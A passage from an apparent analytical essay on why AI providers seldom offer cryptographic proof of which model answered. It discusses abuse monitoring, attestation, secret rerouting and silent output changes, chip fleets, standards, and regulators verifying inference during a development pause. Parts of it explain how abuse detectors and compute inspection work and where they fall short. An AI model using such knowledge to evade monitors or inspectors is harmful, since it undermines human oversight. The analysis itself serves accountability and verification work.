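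The customers with the most reason to doubt a model's identity may also be the least willing to pay for proof. Most people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic trust the company to serve roughly what it advertises, so proof would only confirm what they already believe. People who buy from an obscure reseller have good reason for doubt, but they usually chose it because it was cheap. An honest host in that market could use proof to stand out, but it would have to charge more or earn less than a rival advertising the same model without proof.

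### Monitoring for abuse

Developers want to catch people who use their models for cyberattacks or other serious harm, and some monitoring requires developers to keep prompts. Anthropic requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, as Axios reports in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That kind of monitoring would be impossible if nobody at the provider could read customers' data. Providers have stated this conflict themselves.

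OpenAI set out its answer, Private Safety Processing, in August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its existing automated checks for customers with zero data retention look at each interaction separately. That misses someone who spreads a harmful project over many conversations, works through several accounts, or keeps probing the safeguards. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions:

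1. The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. Automated software examines them together.
3. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, with none of the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can choose to share the conversations with OpenAI to appeal a decision.

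The one exception is images that the system flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report them.

The design has drawbacks for OpenAI. Its staff have to decide whether to cut off a customer based only on a category and a severity score. An honest customer who triggers a false alarm can clear it up only by disclosing the conversations that the system was meant to keep private. When the records sit on the customer's own servers, OpenAI also needs a way to stop a malicious customer from deleting or editing them before the software scans them. OpenAI did not address this in its August announcement, but promised a technical white paper for September.

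Anthropic announced a comparable arrangement, EFS, in September. According to 凤凰网, customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends its signals straight to them without an Anthropic employee reading anything. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, though customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic. Anthropic aimed to make it generally available later in the autumn.

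In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that privacy and safety need not be a trade-off. With attestation, a provider could show customers which monitoring software reads their prompts and what that software can send out. That seems right in principle, but the provider would probably want to hide how its abuse detectors work, because attackers would study them. Customers could then confirm that a detector had not changed, but not what it looks for, so the software around the detector would have to limit what the detector could disclose.

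Abuse monitoring conflicts with privacy but has almost no bearing on verifying model identity. A provider could read and store every prompt for 30 days and still publish a commitment to its weights, sign its replies and prove a random sample of them. FlashProve does not require prompts to be hidden from the provider. Abuse monitoring therefore helps explain why the large labs were late to offer private inference, but not why they haven't offered proof of which model answered.

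### Cost and scarce hardware

OpenAI has said that it is increasing its supply of confidential-computing hardware to prepare for a wider release, which suggests that capacity limits the pilot. This is the most direct statement by a large provider about a practical obstacle. Limited capacity is plausible even though NVIDIA has sold GPUs with a confidential mode for years, because the provider also needs suitable host processors and has to reconfigure its servers.

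The running cost seems manageable on well-tuned servers. Cohere charges Model Vault customers nothing extra for the protection, which is some evidence that the cost is small. But those customers already pay for dedicated hardware and may bear any loss of speed, and Cohere says only that there is no extra charge "as of today".

Cai and colleagues (2025) considered the low overhead encouraging and thought the main barriers were the need for particular hardware and providers' willingness to offer attestation. They are outsiders, but later events have supported their view. Measured overhead has stayed low for several set-ups, yet the large providers have been slow to sell the service.

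FlashProve's overhead is too high to prove every reply in ordinary traffic, but auditing a random sample would take little computation. However, even audits are impossible for most commercial requests, regardless of budget, because of FlashProve's length limit and whole-number arithmetic.

Committing to the weights and signing receipts would take very little computing, yet the large developers offer neither. Cost is a less convincing explanation here than for methods that need more computing. There must be another reason, even if it is only that few people have asked for them.

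### Secret prompts and rerouted requests

Song, whose FlashProve-Next would cover closed models, assumes that developers want to hide their prompts, their model designs and how they route work. This explanation comes from outsiders, and secrecy seems a strong reason not to offer attestation, because reviewers want public source code. A developer's serving software contains years of work on speed, and some of it would reveal to competitors how the model is built.

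Cohere plans to publish its serving stack, so at least one developer is willing to accept this. Cohere may have less to lose than the largest labs, since it competes more on control and privacy than on having the strongest model. On the day it launched the protected tier, it signed a merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha, and its chief executive presented trust as a selling point of the combined company.

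Secrecy is a weaker objection to commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, because these reveal only that something changed and when. A developer could still find that embarrassing or commercially awkward if, for instance, a new commitment appeared the day customers started complaining. This may be one reason providers are reluctant, but none has said so.

Developers also want to be free to send a request to a different model. Claude Fable 5, for example, had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also planned silent changes, which it later withdrew, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes this estimate, thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions of this kind, and objected to a model "that silently corrupts its replies".

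By the spot-check formula, finding a change that affects 0.03% of requests takes about 10,000 random checks. A random audit would be a poor way to find these changes, because they were to fall on very few customers. If those customers sent an average amount of traffic, at least three in ten of their requests would have been affected. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but a few dozen proofs of their own replies would likely have been enough to expose the change.

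Each of the three techniques Anthropic named would break a proof against the original commitment. Modifying the prompt would change the committed input, steering vectors would change the calculation, and a light extra round of training would change the weights. A provider that wants to use any of them secretly has a strong reason to avoid per-reply proofs. Anthropic defended its plan as a safety measure and did not connect it with verification, so the link is an inference.

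A provider that reroutes requests openly can still prove which model answered. It could publish one commitment for Fable 5 and another for the weaker model, and attach to each reply a proof for the model that wrote it. Customers would know when the fallback model had answered, and could complain or go elsewhere, but they would not know whether the safeguard had triggered for the stated reason. To show that, the provider would also have to commit to the classifier and prove its output on the prompt, which should take little computation if the classifier is much smaller than the model. Revealing the classifier's outputs would help an attacker probe it, but visible fallbacks already reveal them.

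So the safety argument for rerouting justifies a list of approved models instead of a single one, but it doesn't justify having no proof unless the provider also thinks users must not know when the safeguard has acted. Anthropic thought so in June for one category of request, then changed its mind under pressure, and another developer could decide differently. Providers could also reroute requests to save money at busy hours, which is a less respectable reason. Cai and colleagues mention this as a possible motive for substitution, while Anthropic has denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand.

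### Mixed chips and constant updates

Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and AMD GPUs, according to co-founder Tom Brown in a video for investors that Willison transcribed. Brown said each chip needs its own software and inference stack, which are expensive and difficult to build. He presented this as an advantage and did not connect it to verification.

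Anthropic's mix of chips might be a problem because customers can't yet check attestations from TPUs or Trainium. If Anthropic attested only its NVIDIA servers, it would have to keep customers who wanted the guarantee on those servers and could no longer send their requests to whichever chips were free. Spare capacity in one pool would not help with a queue in another, so the company would need more hardware in total for the same traffic.

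This would make attested serving a separate product, probably at a higher price or with longer waits, rather than something every customer gets. OpenAI's small pilot looks like the start of such a product. Mixed fleets therefore seem to justify limiting attested serving to some customers, but not withholding it entirely.

The chips matter less for the other methods. Re-execution checks with a tolerance, such as TOPLOC and DiFR, accept small differences between GPUs but become less sensitive when they do. Nobody seems to have published results for them on a fleet like Anthropic's. A commitment like FlashProve-Next's would have to cover every configuration the provider uses. With four chip families, that would mean at least four configurations for each model.

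Serving software also changes often. Anthropic's troubles in August 2025 involved changes to its TPU servers on two consecutive days. Each change to measured software produces a new measurement that someone must decide whether to accept. The strict client that earned NEAR AI its good rating in *Is private inference real yet?* refuses any new version until a reviewer has approved it. This is safer for customers, but an urgent fix cuts them off until the review is done. Volunteer reviewers at teemoon had examined dozens of images from NEAR AI, a small host, between July and November. A developer that updated the software for four kinds of chip once a week would produce more than 200 measurements a year, before counting different models.

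Tetali lists software updates among the open difficulties, so this explanation has some support from inside a provider. Better tools could ease the problem. Customers could accept any version that the provider has entered in a public log, and auditors could review the versions afterwards. A dishonest version might then run for some days before anyone objected. That may be too late to protect privacy, since nobody can recall a leaked contract. The delay is less serious for model identity, because a customer who learns that last week's summary came from the wrong model can ask for another one.

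### Laws, standards and procurement

No law, technical standard or government purchasing rule appears to require a provider to prove which model produced a reply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, technical documentation for general-purpose models, and machine-readable marking of AI-generated content. A provider could comply with all of this and still answer from a model other than the one it documented, and the customer would have no way to tell.

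Selling one model under another's name would breach many contracts, and in most countries it would probably count as deceptive trading. But the customer has to discover the substitution and then convincingly show that it happened. Statistical tests rarely settle whether a host is serving a quantized copy, so a host that quietly does so faces little legal risk.

The existing standards are voluntary and cover only parts of the problem. OpenSSF's specification covers signing model files. OPAQUE's proposed Weight Custody Manifest governs which machines may receive a decryption key. Sharif's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force would have providers sign every output. It comes closest to giving customers proof, but it is still a proposal.

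Companies that have to satisfy auditors mostly show them logs. On Amazon's Bedrock, noze reports, logging of model calls is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it records the input, the output and some details of the call. Such a log, noze points out, proves that the call happened but not which weights served it. There is little sign so far of auditors rejecting logs as evidence of model identity, but if they did, regulated companies would have to ask their providers for something better.

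Hospitals and banks have long had legal duties to protect the data they hold, and they pass those duties on to their suppliers through contracts. This gave providers a reason to work on privacy before verifiable serving.

### Who does want proof of identity?

Developers have a commercial reason of their own to offer verifiable serving. When a reseller passes off a cheap model as Claude, as some audited resellers apparently did, customers may blame Anthropic for the bad answers. According to Constantin, customers of routing services could also check that they had not received a distilled copy, a smaller model trained to imitate the original's answers. This year, labs have accused rivals of distilling their models.

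A developer could address this by signing its replies, which doesn't require cryptographic proof of inference. Perhaps developers see little benefit in doing so for unofficial resellers, many of which operate in countries where the developer doesn't sell. Signatures would expose fraudulent resellers, but they would also make honest unofficial ones more credible. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't apply to official partners and gateways.

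Outside evaluators have a stronger need, because a safety test means little if the public gets a different model. Evaluators are few, so they bring in almost no revenue, but developers want their approval. An evaluator could require a cryptographic commitment to the weights before publishing results, then ask for a few hundred proofs or an attested server, which would take far less capacity than offering verification to all customers. The developer could later use the same commitment for all customers.

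Security teams inside the labs are another possible audience for proofs. Razzaq lists detecting tampered inference servers among Anthropic's proposed uses. An intruder who changes a model's replies might also be able to change the monitoring software on the same server, but could not produce a valid proof for the altered replies. November's break-in at NEAR AI makes this threat easy to imagine. A lab would gain this protection without publishing anything, so proofs may first come into regular use on labs' own servers.

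The most ambitious demand comes from people who want governments to be able to limit AI development. Razzaq lists four uses for proofs, and two are for regulators, who could enforce a list of approved models and confirm that hardware is running inference. The second would help them enforce rules on the pace of development. Constantin connects the work with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace frontier AI development.

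Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains how this might work. Inspectors would monitor a set of chips and check that the operator used them only to run permitted models. They could rerun a random sample of the work or ask for zero-knowledge proofs. This would let rival countries or companies check on one another during a coordinated pause that bans training but allows inference. The policy plan AI 2040 recommends developing this kind of verification first and verified training afterwards.

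Unlike a customer, an inspector would also have to account for undeclared computation, which proofs about individual replies do not cover. Suppose a chip can generate 8,000 tokens a second and its operator declares 5,000. An inspector could verify a sample of the declared tokens, find them all genuine, and still not know whether the operator had used the remaining capacity for training.

Lui supports work on inference verification but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. The alternative is to verify training, for example by checking that no training run exceeds an agreed amount of computation. This is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue, which governments might accept more readily than a complete stop.

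No government appears to have adopted either scheme. If one did, providers would have to build much of the verification system that customers have not yet asked for, including commitments to weights and a way to check random samples of replies. Whether API customers would benefit depends on who could see the results. If inspectors kept the commitments and proofs confidential, the law firm would know only that a regulator was satisfied.
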